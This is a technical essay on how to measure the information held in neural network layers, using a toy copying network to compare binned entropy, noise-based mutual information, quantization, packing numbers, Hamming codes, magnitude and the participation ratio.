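Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, use a sum of this kind only as an upper limit. With m bins per neuron and d neurons, the binned entropy can't exceed d log₂ m. For 30 bins, the limit is 39 bits for eight neurons, which is far above the true size, and 4.9 bits for one neuron, which is below it.

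### Gaussian noise on the activations

The other remedy adds an independent random number to each activation, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The information that survives is I(X; T + Z), where Z is the list of random numbers, and it is finite even for continuous inputs. Goldfeld and colleagues compare adding this noise to sending messages over a noisy channel, and describe the surviving information as roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters still distinguishable under the noise.

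For a neuron with the two equally likely values 0 and s, the surviving information is

1 − E[log₂(1 + exp(−a²/2 − ag))], with a = s/σ,

where g is a standard normal random number and E denotes the average over g. In the one-neuron-per-bit code, the digits and the noise are independent across neurons, so the layer's total is eight times this. In the repeated code, averaging four copies halves the noise, which has the same effect as doubling s. In the unequal-scale code, each neuron has its own value of a, and we add the eight results.

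For the single-neuron code at σ = s, the noisy activation is spread almost evenly over a range of about 256s. Gaussian noise has the same entropy as a uniform distribution of width 4.13σ, so about log₂(256/4.13) ≈ 6.0 bits of information survive.

| Code | σ = s/8 | σ = s/4 | σ = s/2 | σ = s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-neuron-per-bit | 8.0 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| Scrambled | 8.0 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
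| Repeated (r = 4) | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| Unequal-scale | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Single-neuron | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The one-hot code also gives 8.0 bits at σ = s/8, but only about 0.7 bits at σ = s, where noise usually raises at least one of the 255 inactive neurons above the active one.

Unlike binned entropy, this measure doesn't depend on where a grid is placed. It falls smoothly as the noise grows, and all six codes agree when the noise is small enough. With larger noise, they differ because some codes are more robust than others. The single-neuron code keeps 6 bits at σ = s because noise of that size mostly damages the last few digits, while in the one-neuron-per-bit code it damages all eight equally. Neither code still supports the identity map at that noise level. Rounding to the nearest possible value recovers the whole string about 38% of the time with the single-neuron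 code and 5% with the one-neuron-per-bit code.

The information depends on s and σ only through their ratio, s/σ. Dividing T + Z by σ is reversible, so it doesn't change the information, and it leaves activations with gap s/σ and noise of standard deviation 1. Rescaling the activations while keeping σ fixed changes the ratio and therefore the result.

With Saxe and colleagues' own settings, the measured information depends heavily on the scale of the activations. Alongside binning, they used an upper limit on the information that survives the noise, which they calculated from the distances between activation vectors with a noise variance σ² of 0.1. For the one-neuron-per-bit code, their formula simplifies to 8 × (1 − log₂(1 + exp(−s²/2σ²))). At s = 1 this gives 7.9 bits, while the exact value is about 6.3. Rescaling the activations to s = 0.1 reduces the upper limit to 0.3 bits. Saxe and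 colleagues acknowledge the problem, describing a family of linear networks that compute exactly the same function but have different amounts of information once noise is added. They conclude that networks with different architectures may no longer be comparable.

Making σ proportional to the layer's largest activation fixes the rescaling problem but lowers the measured bits for some codes. If σ is one eighth of that activation, the one-neuron-per-bit code measures 8.0 bits at any scale. For the single-neuron code, whose largest activation is 255s, σ is then about 32s, and the code measures only 1.3 bits. The unequal-scale code measures 2.6. Making σ proportional to each neuron's own range would restore the unequal-scale code to 8.0 bits, but not the single-neuron code, and it would again count the neuron with rounding error as a full bit.

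How the noise is scaled also matters. Chelombiev and colleagues also tried noise that adapts to the layer, but they multiplied its variance, starting from 0.001, by the largest activation, rather than its standard deviation. Dividing the activations by 1,000 therefore divides σ by only about 32. For the one-neuron-per-bit code with s = 1, their rule gives σ = 0.032 and essentially 8 bits. With s = 0.001, it gives σ = 0.001, which equals the gap, and 1.3 bits.

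### Noise that is part of the network

So far, noise has been added only to take the measurement. Some networks also run with noise, and for them the dependence on s/σ is not a defect. Suppose every activation in a copying network receives noise with σ = 0.1, and the decoder sets its thresholds at s/2. With s = 1, the network gets a digit wrong about three times in ten million. After rescaling to s = 0.1, it gets 31% of digits wrong. Since rescaling now changes how accurately the network copies, a measure of its state should change too.

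Goldfeld and colleagues therefore require the noise to be part of the network during both training and use. To check that such networks still resemble ordinary ones, they trained image classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ after each hidden layer's activation function. On average, the classifier made 50 errors on the validation images without noise, 50 with σ = 0.05, 51 with σ = 0.1, 86 with σ = 0.2 and about 2,200 with σ = 0.5. Up to about σ = 0.1, the activations also stayed similar to those of the noiseless network.

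That result supports studying noisy networks as models of ordinary ones, but it doesn't determine the right σ for an existing network without noise. A copying network with s = 0.001 works perfectly without noise and fails completely with σ = 0.1. If we trained it with the noise, it could learn a larger gap, but we would be measuring a different network.

### Noise on the weights

One can also disturb the weights instead of the activations. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, start from the observation that if changing a weight doesn't affect the network's errors, one can store it imprecisely, so it holds little information about the task. They choose a distribution P over weights before seeing the data and a distribution Q afterwards, and look for the Q that minimises

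E[L(w)] + β KL(Q‖P).

Here L(w) is the network's error on the training data, which is averaged over weights drawn from Q, and β sets how much errors count relative to bits. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra information needed to specify weights from Q to someone who knows only P. The information in the weights is the value of this divergence at the best Q.

Achille and colleagues leave open whether the noise should be additive or multiplicative, and call the choice of code "an arbitrary choice akin to a choice of unit in measuring information". But the two kinds of noise behave very differently under rescaling. In the one-neuron-per-bit code, each digit passes through an incoming weight s and an outgoing weight 1/s. If we add small independent noise of standard deviation τ to both weights, the output for a digit of 1 has an error of about τ√(s² + 1/s²). This error is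 1.4τ at s = 1 and 10τ at s = 0.1, so the rescaled network tolerates only about one-seventh as much weight noise.

With proportional noise, the weights become s(1 + ε₁) and (1 + ε₂)/s, and their product is (1 + ε₁)(1 + ε₂) at every scale. If P is also uniform in the logarithm of the weight over a wide range, specifying a weight to a given percentage takes the same amount of information whether the weight is large or small. Rescaling therefore doesn't affect a measure based on proportional weight noise, even if each neuron is rescaled by a different factor. A normal distribution centred on zero doesn't have this property, because under it large weights take more information to specify than small ones.

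The information in the weights measures the size of the network's instructions, which the first section distinguished from the size of its state, so it still isn't n bits for the identity map. Packing the string into one neuron reduces the number of weights but requires each to be much more precise. In the one-neuron-per-bit code with output thresholds at 1/2, the network still works when both weights on a digit's path are 29% too small. In the single-neuron code, errors of up to a fraction δ in the eight incoming weights can shift the activation by up to 255δs. This shift must stay below s/2, so δ must be below 1/510, or about 0.2%.

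Achille and colleagues also define the effective information in the activations as the information about the input that survives when the weights carry this kind of noise. It is closer to a measure of the state, but it reverses the ranking in the table above. In the one-neuron-per-bit code, a digit of 0 sends nothing through its weight, so its neuron stays at exactly zero however noisy the weight is. All 8 bits survive as long as the noise doesn't turn the other neurons off. In the single-neuron code, proportional weight noise of 1% shifts the activation for 11111111 by about 1.5s and leaves roughly 6.3 bits on average. Which code is more robust therefore depends on where the noise enters.

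### The dispute over compression

These choices were central to a dispute over how neural networks learn. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained networks to sort all 4,096 strings of 12 bits into two classes. The networks' layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2, and their tanh activation function limited activations to between −1 and 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins and computed how much information the binned activations held about the input and about the correct class. They did this for 50 random initialisations.

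Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found two phases of training. For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the class. Over the following thousands of epochs, the layers lost information about the input. The researchers called this second phase compression. They attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small samples of the data, and suggested that compression was largely responsible for the networks' good performance on new data.

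The idea comes from the information bottleneck, a theory in which a good representation keeps information about the class and discards the rest. The identity map's correct output is the input itself, so a network that returns every string correctly can't have discarded any information. Any fall in its measured information must therefore come from the measurement.

A single tanh neuron can produce such a fall. The neuron receives the 8-bit string as one of 256 evenly spaced numbers between −1 and 1, multiplied by a weight v. Its 256 outputs are all different for every v above zero, so its mutual information with the input is always 8 bits. With 30 bins between −1 and 1, its binned entropy is 1.9 bits at v = 0.1, 4.5 bits at v = 1 and 2.2 bits at v = 10. All the outputs share a few bins near zero when v is small, and most fall in the two end bins when v is large. If training steadily increases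 v, binned entropy rises and then falls.

Saxe and colleagues explained the original result using a similar one-neuron model with normally distributed input. They reproduced the compression with tanh, but it disappeared from the hidden layers when they switched to ReLU and 100 bins. Networks trained on the full dataset at each step compressed about as much as those trained on random samples, which is strong evidence against the proposal that random sampling causes the compression. The team also found that some networks performed well without compressing, and others compressed but performed badly on new data.

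With bins and noise adapted to each layer, Chelombiev and colleagues found compression in some ReLU networks and not in others, though the networks differed only in their random starting weights. Averaged over 50 starts, the gains and losses mostly cancelled. Adding an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, produced clear compression. Because the adaptive bins follow the distribution of activations, their results aren't directly comparable with those from fixed bins. Geiger makes the same point about the whole literature. Of the 20 entries in Geiger's survey table, 6 report compression, 5 report none, and 9 have mixed results.

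Goldfeld and colleagues proposed that the curves arise because binned entropy tracks how tightly the activation vectors cluster. They retrained the tanh network with noise of standard deviation 0.005 in its hidden layers, so that the information could change. In the fifth layer, the information rose until about epoch 28, as the activation vectors spread out, and started to fall around epoch 80, as vectors from the same class moved together. The binned entropy, with bins ten times as wide as the noise's standard deviation, had different values but followed the same pattern. When they pushed the rows of each weight matrix towards being perpendicular and of equal length, few neurons reached the ends of their range and the compression vanished. Accuracy on new data was 98%, up from 97%.

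*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) concludes that the rises and falls in noiseless networks come from rounding. The identity map supports this conclusion for binned entropy, but it doesn't show that all reported compression is an artefact, because a classifier, unlike a copying network, can lose information about its input and still do its task.

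### Networks that round their own activations

Lorenzen and colleagues removed the estimation problem by making the rounding part of the network. They trained quantized networks, in which each neuron's activation is rounded to one of 2^k evenly spaced values between the smallest and largest activation in its layer. The next layer receives only the rounded value. The number of states is therefore finite, so they could compute the mutual information exactly by counting.

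The experiment used k = 8 and the same 4,096 strings. It was run 50 times each for tanh and ReLU networks, with 8,000 epochs of training per run. The output layer compressed in both networks, but the only hidden layer that compressed was the last one in the tanh network. So some of the original compression was real, at least in networks with 8-bit activations, but it was much less widespread than it had appeared in the 30-bin plots.

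Lorenzen and colleagues also reran the binned measurements on ordinary networks with 30, 100 and 256 bins. The estimated information increased with the number of bins in every layer. For ReLU with 30 bins, the estimates broke the rule that a later layer can't contain more information about the class than an earlier one, since everything it receives comes through that earlier layer.

In the quantized networks, almost no information was lost between layers at 32 bits. At 4 bits, the plots resembled those made by binning, but the networks fitted the data less well. Lorenzen and colleagues take this as a sign that coarse bins ignore information that an ordinary network needs.

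The identity map illustrates the difference from binning. If we round the hidden layer of each code to 8-bit precision in this way, all six codes keep their 8 bits, including the single-neuron code, which has exactly 256 values. At 4-bit precision, the single-neuron code keeps only 16 states, or 4 bits, so its network can return at most 16 of the 256 strings correctly. The unequal-scale code loses the digits with gaps s, 2s and 4s, which leaves 5 bits and at most 32 correct strings. The four codes whose neurons all use the values 0 and s keep 8 bits, and their networks still return all 256 strings correctly.

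In each case the measured size matches what the network can do, because the decoder receives the same rounded values that we count. Rescaling the whole layer makes no difference, since the grid scales with it. Rescaling one neuron can change the measured size, but then it can also change the network's output. The method passes the checks because the tolerance is part of the network. For a network that runs at full precision, we would have to choose a grid ourselves, and post-hoc rounding has the same problems as before.

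Exact counting also has a practical limit. On MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues saw the measured information change in the hidden layers only when they forced the images through a layer of two neurons, which limited accuracy to about 90%. Wider networks exceeded 95%, but even at 8-bit precision nearly every image had its own activation vector in every hidden layer, so the measured information was just the logarithm of the number of images, as with ordinary mutual information.

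### Clustering as the quantity of interest

Defenders of binned measurements can accept most of this and still want to use them. Goldfeld and colleagues argue that clustering is the phenomenon worth studying and that binned entropy tracks it with little computation. Geiger says that the geometric reading gives these plots "a renewed justification", because they summarise a layer in two numbers per epoch and can show the effects of different training methods. That seems reasonable for a classifier, where moving images of the same digit closer together may be part of the solution.

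Binned entropy works poorly in wide layers even for this purpose. In an MNIST network studied by Goldfeld and colleagues, two bins per neuron were enough to give almost every one of 10,000 images a unique list of bin numbers. The total binned entropy hardly changed during training, although the distances between activation vectors showed clear clustering and most individual neurons in the third layer lost binned entropy. The one-hot code has the same problem in a milder form. If a bin edge falls between 0 and s, the code's binned entropy is 8 bits even when the bins are hundreds of times wider than s.

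Recent work has mostly kept the information-theoretic vocabulary and changed the network. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains image classifiers with Gaussian noise after each activation layer and treats the noise level as a setting to tune for performance. Under that rule, training would favor increasing a copying network's gap until the noise no longer mattered, and the measure would then approach n bits for any code the network learned to use reliably.

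## Counting activations by the distance between them

A bin edge can separate two activations that are almost equal. We can avoid bin edges by comparing whole activation vectors and counting two as the same when the distance between them is no larger than the tolerance. But this rule doesn't sort the vectors into groups. In the one-neuron-per-bit code with a tolerance of s, for example, the vectors for 000 and 001 are s apart, so they count as the same, and so do the vectors for 001 and 011. But the vectors for 000 and 011 are 1.41s apart, so they count as different. Once the tolerance reaches the smallest distance in a code, the number of different vectors has no single definition, and mathematicians use two.

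### Packing and covering numbers

The packing number at tolerance ε is the size of the largest set of vectors that are all more than ε apart, and its base-2 logarithm is the ε-capacity. The covering number is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that together contain every vector, and its base-2 logarithm is the ε-entropy. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Kolmogorov defined ε-entropy in 1956, drawing on information theory. *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces* (Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov, 1959) works out both quantities for sets of functions.

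Lim and Franceschetti (2015), in *Information Without Rolling Dice*, explain the difference between packing and covering numbers in terms of communication and storage. In communication, a sender picks a vector, noise moves it by at most r, and a receiver has to identify the original. This works without error as long as every two vectors are more than 2r apart, so the packing number at 2r is the size of the largest set of messages that the receiver can always tell apart. In storage, someone replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a table, and the covering number is the size of the smallest table that never introduces an error larger than ε. The identity map is a communication problem, since the decoder has to recover the string from the hidden layer, so the packing number is the more natural measure. But the packing number allows no errors, and Gaussian noise always causes a few. Lim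 and Franceschetti also define a version in between, in which the regions of uncertainty around the vectors may overlap slightly.

The packing number M and the covering number N satisfy M(2ε) ≤ N(ε) ≤ M(ε). *Metric entropy of causal, discrete-time LTI systems* (2022) has a short proof. The left-hand inequality holds because a ball of radius ε can't contain two vectors that are more than 2ε apart. The right-hand inequality holds because every vector outside a largest possible packing must be within ε of some member, or we could add it to the packing, so balls of radius ε around the members cover everything.

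The covering number also depends on where the balls may be centred. If a centre can be anywhere, one ball of radius s/2 placed halfway between the activations for 000 and 001 covers both, so the covering number of the one-neuron-per-bit code halves at a tolerance of only s/2. In the figures below, each centre must be an activation vector, so both numbers are 2^n for every code as long as the tolerance is below the code's smallest distance.

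### Seven neurons and the Hamming code

At n = 7, the one-neuron-per-bit code has 128 activation vectors, which are the corners of a seven-dimensional cube with side s. Suppose first that the distance between two vectors is the largest difference in any one neuron. Any two different vectors are then exactly s apart, so the layer's measured size is 7 bits at any tolerance below s and 0 bits from s upwards.

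With Euclidean distance, the vectors for two strings that differ in d digits are √d·s apart, and the size falls in steps. Each range in the table includes its lower end.

| Tolerance | Packing number | Bits | Covering number | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below s | 128 | 7 | 128 | 7 |
| s to 1.41s | 64 | 6 | 16 | 4 |
| 1.41s to 1.73s | 16 | 4 | 7 | 2.8 |
| 1.73s to 2s | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2s to 2.65s | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
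| 2.65s and above | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The packing numbers come from the theory of error-correcting codes. In *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, Hamming (1950) wanted digital computers to survive faults. Two relay computers that Bell Telephone Laboratories had built for the US Army's Aberdeen Proving Grounds together had about two or three relay failures a day in their early period, which often halted unattended calculations. Hamming treated strings as corners of a cube and asked how many one can choose if every two must differ in at least a given number of digits. If the minimum is two, a machine can detect one faulty digit because the resulting string is outside the chosen set. If the minimum is three, it can also correct the fault because the correct string is still the closest one in the set.

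If any two strings in a set must differ in at least two digits, the set can have at most 64 strings. This is because all the strings can be divided into 64 pairs that differ only in the last digit, and the set can include only one string from each pair. The strings with an even number of ones reach this limit.

If any two chosen strings must differ in at least three digits, the groups formed by each chosen string and the seven strings that differ from it in one digit can't overlap. Each group has eight strings, so there are at most 128/8 = 16 groups. Hamming's code reaches 16 by using four digits for information and three as checks. The checks make the number of ones even in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, in positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and in positions 4, 5, 6 and 7. If a fault turns 0111100 into 0111000, the first and third checks fail and the second holds. Writing 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise,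 with the third check first, gives 101, which is binary for 5, the position of the fault. Since the 16 groups include all 128 strings, the 16 chosen strings also form the best covering with radius s.

The 8 strings in this code with an even number of ones differ from each other in at least four digits. No set of nine seven-digit strings can do this. Nine strings form 36 pairs, which would need at least 4 × 36 = 144 differences in total. Each digit can differ in at most 20 of those pairs, so seven digits give at most 7 × 20 = 140. Similarly, three strings can't all differ from each other in at least five digits, because the three pairs would need 15 differences and seven digits give at most 14.

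The packing number therefore passes the tolerance check. It gives 7 bits as long as every pair of vectors is distinguishable, and fewer once some pairs are not. The lower values, 6 or 4 bits, are the size of an easier task in which the network has to return only 64 or 16 well-chosen strings. The two distances stop giving 7 bits at the same point and differ only on the easier tasks. This isn't true of every code. In the repeated code with r = 4, neighbouring vectors are 2s apart by Euclidean distance but only s apart in any one neuron.

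The packing number also depends on the closest pairs, which a measure that averages over pairs can hide. *Bound by semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) studies models that treat two inputs as similar if they are within a distance ε. In its identification test, the model sees two random inputs, then one of them again, and has to say which one it was. The probability of a correct answer is 1 − b/2, where b is the average share of inputs within ε of a given input. For seven neurons and ε = s, b is 8/128 and the model is right 97% of the time, although the layer can no longer support the identity map. If the model has to choose among all 128 strings instead, eight are within ε and it is right one time in eight.

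### Tolerances set as a fraction of the largest distance

A tolerance in fixed units fails the rescaling check, as a fixed bin width does. One remedy is to make the tolerance a fixed fraction of the largest distance between any two activation vectors. Rescaling the layer then changes the tolerance and the distances by the same factor.

However, the smallest distance is a different fraction of the largest in each code. The fraction is 1/√n in the one-neuron-per-bit code, 1/255 in the single-neuron code at n = 8, and 1 in the one-hot code. The table gives the packing number in bits at two relative tolerances, for n = 8 and Euclidean distance.

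| Code | Smallest distance ÷ largest | Tolerance of 10% | Tolerance of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-neuron-per-bit | 35% | 8 | 7 |
| Scrambled | 35% | 8 | 7 |
| Repeated (r = 4) | 35% | 8 | 7 |
| One-hot | 100% | 8 | 8 |
| Unequal-scale | 0.68% | 4 | 2 |
| Single-neuron | 0.39% | 3.3 | 1.6 |

A tolerance of 0.3% would give 8 bits for all six codes, but we can only choose it because we know n. At n = 9 the smallest distance in the single-neuron code is 1/511 of the largest, or 0.2%, which is below the tolerance, so the measure fails again. In the one-neuron-per-bit code this ratio shrinks more slowly as n grows, but a 10% tolerance still stops working at n = 100. Setting the tolerance to a fraction of the smallest distance would always give n bits, but it would also count any difference caused by rounding, so the tolerance would in effect be zero.

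### Scanning the tolerance

One can compute the packing number at many tolerances rather than one, and look for a range over which it stays constant. This requires an estimate of the numerical jitter, the small differences between activation vectors when the same string goes through the network more than once, for example on different hardware or in a different batch.

Suppose we run each of the 256 strings ten times, jitter moves every vector by at most η, and the smallest distance between the jitter-free vectors of different strings is d. If every run gives a slightly different vector, there are 2,560 vectors, and the measure at zero tolerance is 11.3 bits. Two runs of the same string are at most 2η apart, so each string counts at most once when the tolerance is 2η or more. Runs of different strings are at least d − 2η apart, so each string counts at least once when the tolerance is below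 d − 2η. Between these two tolerances, the measure is exactly 8 bits.

This plateau passes the rescaling check if the jitter scales with the activations, as floating-point rounding error roughly does. Rescaling then shifts the whole curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing the plateau's height or width. The plateau also passes the recoding check, because all six codes have one at 8 bits when the jitter is small enough. The codes differ after the plateau. The one-hot code drops from 8 bits to 0 in one step, while the single-neuron code falls to 7 bits at s, 6.4 at 2s and 6 at 3s, with no sharp drop to mark where the plateau ends.

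Finding the largest packing exactly takes too long for most layers. The usual shortcut is to go through the vectors in some order and keep each one that is more than ε from all those kept so far. The result can depend on the order. At n = 7 and a tolerance of s, a search that starts with the 16 strings of Hamming's code can add no others and gives 4 bits, while one that starts with the even strings gives 6. On the plateau the order makes no difference, because the search always keeps exactly one vector for each string. Getting the same count from several random orders is a useful sign that the tolerance is on a plateau.

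The plateau can disappear for several reasons, and jitter is the simplest. The plateau is certain to exist only if η is below d/4, but a decoder that chooses the nearest undisturbed vector works up to d/2. When η is between d/4 and d/2, the network can still return every string, but the scan may not show a plateau.

A coarse number format can also remove the plateau. The single-neuron code for n = 8 just fits into bfloat16, where neighbouring numbers between 128 and 256 are 1 apart. With s = 1, a rounding error of one step turns one string's activation into another's, so the jitter is as large as the gap. In single precision, neighbouring numbers in that range are about 0.000015 apart, and the plateau can extend over more than four orders of magnitude.

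Rescaling one neuron creates a different problem, a second plateau. If we multiply one neuron of the one-neuron-per-bit code by 0.001 and compensate in the next layer, the curve is at 8 bits up to 0.001s and at 7 bits from 0.001s to s. With jitter of 0.0001s, the 7-bit plateau is much longer, so picking the longest plateau gives the wrong answer. The right choice is the first plateau above the jitter. This rule also handles the neuron from the previous section whose only activity is a rounding error. Its extra bit disappears below the jitter, and the scan gives 7 bits for the other seven digits.

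A layer with continuous inputs may have no plateau, because each halving of the tolerance can add more bits until the number format runs out of digits. Mathematicians then study how fast the number of bits grows. *Metric-Entropy Limits on the Approximation of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Pan, Hutter and Bölcskei, 2024) does this for the functions that networks approximate. For functions of one variable with m derivatives of limited size, the number of bits needed to specify one to within ε grows roughly as (1/ε)^(1/m). For the activation vectors of the identity map, the growth stops at n bits, so the scan can work here but may be much less informative for an image classifier.

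### The magnitude of a metric space

Packing numbers change in jumps because two vectors are either within the tolerance or not. Magnitude replaces this yes-or-no test with a similarity that decreases smoothly with distance. *The magnitude of metric spaces* (Leinster, 2010) developed it from category theory, but Solow and Polasky had already used the same quantity in ecology in 1994. They called it an "effective number of species", in which two closely related species count as little more than one.

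To calculate the magnitude of a set of vectors, define the similarity of vectors a and b as e^(−t·d(a,b)), where d is the distance and t is a scale factor. Then find a weight w(b) for each vector so that

Σ_b e^(−t·d(a,b)) w(b) = 1 for every a,

and add up the weights. Vectors with many near neighbours get small weights, because their neighbours already contribute most of the required total. The scale factor works like the reciprocal of a tolerance. When t is large, all similarities between different vectors are close to zero, every weight is close to 1 and the magnitude approaches the number of vectors. When t is small, the vectors in each of the six codes together count as little more than one.

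For two vectors a distance s apart, both weights are 1/(1 + e^(−ts)), so the magnitude is 2/(1 + e^(−ts)), which Leinster writes as 1 + tanh(ts/2). The one-neuron-per-bit code consists of n such pairs, one for each neuron. If we use city-block distance, the sum of the differences in all neurons, distances add across neurons and similarities multiply. Leinster proves that magnitudes then multiply as well. The magnitude of the whole code is therefore (2/(1 + e^(−ts)))^n, and its base-2 logarithm is

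n(1 − log₂(1 + e^(−ts))).

The single-neuron code needs a formula for points on a line, which *The magnitude of a metric space* (2016) provides. The magnitude is 1 plus the sum of tanh(t·g/2) over all gaps g between neighbouring points, which here gives 1 + 255·tanh(ts/2). In the one-hot code every two vectors are 2s apart, since they differ in two neurons. Each vector then has the same weight, and the magnitude is 256/(1 + 255e^(−2ts)). The repeated and unequal-scale codes follow from the product rule. At n = 8, the sizes in bits are:

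| Code | ts = 0.1 | ts = 1 | ts = 3 | ts = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-neuron-per-bit | 0.6 | 4.4 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Scrambled | 0.6 | 4.4 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| One-hot | 0.3 | 2.8 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Repeated (r = 4) | 2.1 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Unequal-scale | 4.6 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Single-neuron | 3.8 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 8.0 |

All six codes approach 8 bits as t grows, but at any fixed t the result depends on the scale of the activations. At t = 1, rescaling the one-neuron-per-bit code from s = 1 to s = 0.1 reduces the result from 4.4 bits to 0.6. Leinster treats magnitude as a function of t because the unit of distance is arbitrary. We can then look for a plateau in that function again.

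To show the correct size, magnitude needs the gap between a neuron's values to be much larger relative to the jitter than the packing number does. Suppose seven neurons each take two values s apart, and an eighth takes two values only j apart because of jitter, so the correct size is 7 bits. The seven neurons fall short by less than 0.05 bits only if ts is above 5.3, and the eighth adds less than 0.05 bits only if tj is below 0.07. Both conditions can hold only if s is at least 75 times j. The packing number gives 7 bits at distances between j and s, however close j and s are.

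Weak similarities also add up. At n = 8, every vector in the one-hot code has 255 equally distant neighbours, and the measure is still one bit too low at ts = 2.8. At n = 20 it is one bit too low at ts = 6.9, although the distance between neighbours hasn't changed. With the single-neuron code, it is one bit too low at about ts = 1.1 for both lengths. So even the value of ts at which the measure becomes reliable depends on the code.

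The measured size also depends on the choice of distance. At ts = 1, the one-neuron-per-bit code measures 4.4 bits with city-block distance and 2.7 with Euclidean distance. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that common similarity measures assume a particular metric, although the coordinates of a hidden representation aren't unique. For instance, rotating all four pairs of neurons in a linear version of the one-neuron-per-bit code by 45 degrees raises its city-block magnitude at ts = 1 from 4.4 to 4.8 bits. The rotation doesn't change the Euclidean magnitude, but the simple product formula doesn't apply to Euclidean distance.

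### Magnitude in recent work on neural networks

Most researchers who apply magnitude to neural networks want to know how varied a set of representations is, or how it changes. *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations* (Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues, 2023) compares whole magnitude functions over a range of scales to estimate the diversity of representations and to detect mode collapse, where a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. Comparing whole functions avoids depending on a single t, but it also gives different results for the single-neuron and one-hot codes. This is reasonable for a measure of diversity but fails the recoding check for a measure of size. *Magnitude Distance* (2026), which uses magnitude to compare datasets, lists other applications in clustering and in the study of generalization.

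*Cardinality augmented loss functions* (2026) adds magnitude to the training loss of classifiers. Magnitude changes smoothly with the distances, so gradient descent can optimize it. On a hidden layer, however, a loss that rewarded magnitude at fixed t would also reward scaling up the activations. At t = 1, increasing s from 1 to 5 raises the magnitude of the one-neuron-per-bit code from 4.4 to 7.9 bits without changing the function.

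*Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar, 2026) shows how much the scale can matter in practice. The paper's magnitude potential measures how well a set of points represents another point z, by multiplying each point's similarity to z by that point's weight and adding the results. For the one-neuron-per-bit code with city-block distance, the potential of one activation vector with respect to the other 255 is 1 − (1 − e^(−ts))^8. The potential is 0.97 at ts = 1, where the other vectors make that vector nearly redundant, and 0.05 at ts = 5.

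In their main experiment, Torkamani and colleagues trained an image classifier on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 and computed potentials from its logits, the scores it assigns to the classes. For each image, they divided the potential with respect to its own class by the potential with respect to all classes. They compared this ratio with the image's memorization score, which estimates how much a network's success on the image depends on having trained on it. Other researchers had needed to train 4,000 networks to obtain those scores.

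The rank correlation was −0.76 at t = 0.2, stronger than the 0.66 for the entropy of the classifier's predictions. At t = 0.05 it was −0.62, weaker than the correlation for entropy. Finding the best t this way requires the hard-to-obtain scores that the ratio is meant to replace. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant has the same effect as changing t, even though it doesn't change which class the classifier chooses for any image.

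## Measures computed from the spread of activations

Packing numbers and magnitude both compare activation vectors pair by pair. A more common approach, which requires less computation, is to summarise how widely a layer's activations spread and in how many directions.

### Covariance and the participation ratio

A neuron's variance is the average squared difference between its activation and its mean. A neuron that is 0 for half the strings and s for the other half is always s/2 from its mean, so its variance is s²/4. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their differences from their means, which is zero if they vary independently. The covariance matrix has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are the variances along perpendicular directions for which activations along different directions are uncorrelated. Rotating the layer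 or adding a constant to a neuron doesn't change the eigenvalues.

The participation ratio turns the eigenvalues λ into a count:

(Σλ)² / Σλ².

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer count of the non-zero eigenvalues, because a plain count is sensitive to very small ones. *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2025) gives the motivation: if activity varies by similar amounts along D directions and very little along the rest, the ratio is about D. For n = 8 the codes give:

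| Code | Non-zero eigenvalues | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One-neuron-per-bit | 8 of s²/4 | 8 |
| Scrambled | 8 of s²/4 | 8 |
| Repeated (r = 4) | 8 of s² | 8 |
| One-hot | 255 of s²/256 | 255 |
| Unequal-scale | s²/4, s², 4s², … 4,096s² | 1.67 |
| Single-neuron | 1 of 5,461s² | 1 |

In the repeated code, the four copies of a digit vary together along one direction, so the copies add variance but no new directions. The one-hot code has 255 directions rather than 256 because its activations always add up to s. In the unequal-scale code, the first digit's neuron accounts for three quarters of the variance, and all the other neurons together account for the remaining quarter.

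The 8 in the first three rows is the number of dimensions. It equals the number of bits only because each dimension holds one bit. If four neurons each store two bits, by taking the values 0, s, 2s and 3s, the layer still holds 8 bits but its participation ratio is 4.

Measures computed from the covariance matrix alone cannot distinguish some layers that hold different numbers of bits, as the seven-digit codes from the previous section show. Suppose a layer can produce only the 16 activation vectors of Hamming's code. Each digit is 1 in half of them, and any two digits take the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often. The covariance matrix is therefore the same as for all 128 vectors, and the participation ratio is 7 in both cases. Both are also the same for the 8 vectors in Hamming's code that have an even number of ones. The layer with all 128 vectors holds 7 bits, the one with 16 holds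 4, and the one with 8 holds 3.

Some researchers don't subtract each neuron's mean activation. For the one-neuron-per-bit code, the uncentred participation ratio is 4n/(n + 3), which is 2.9 at n = 8 and stays below 4 for all n. Centring matters because the next layer's biases can absorb any constant, so a neuron's mean gives no information about how many states the layer has.

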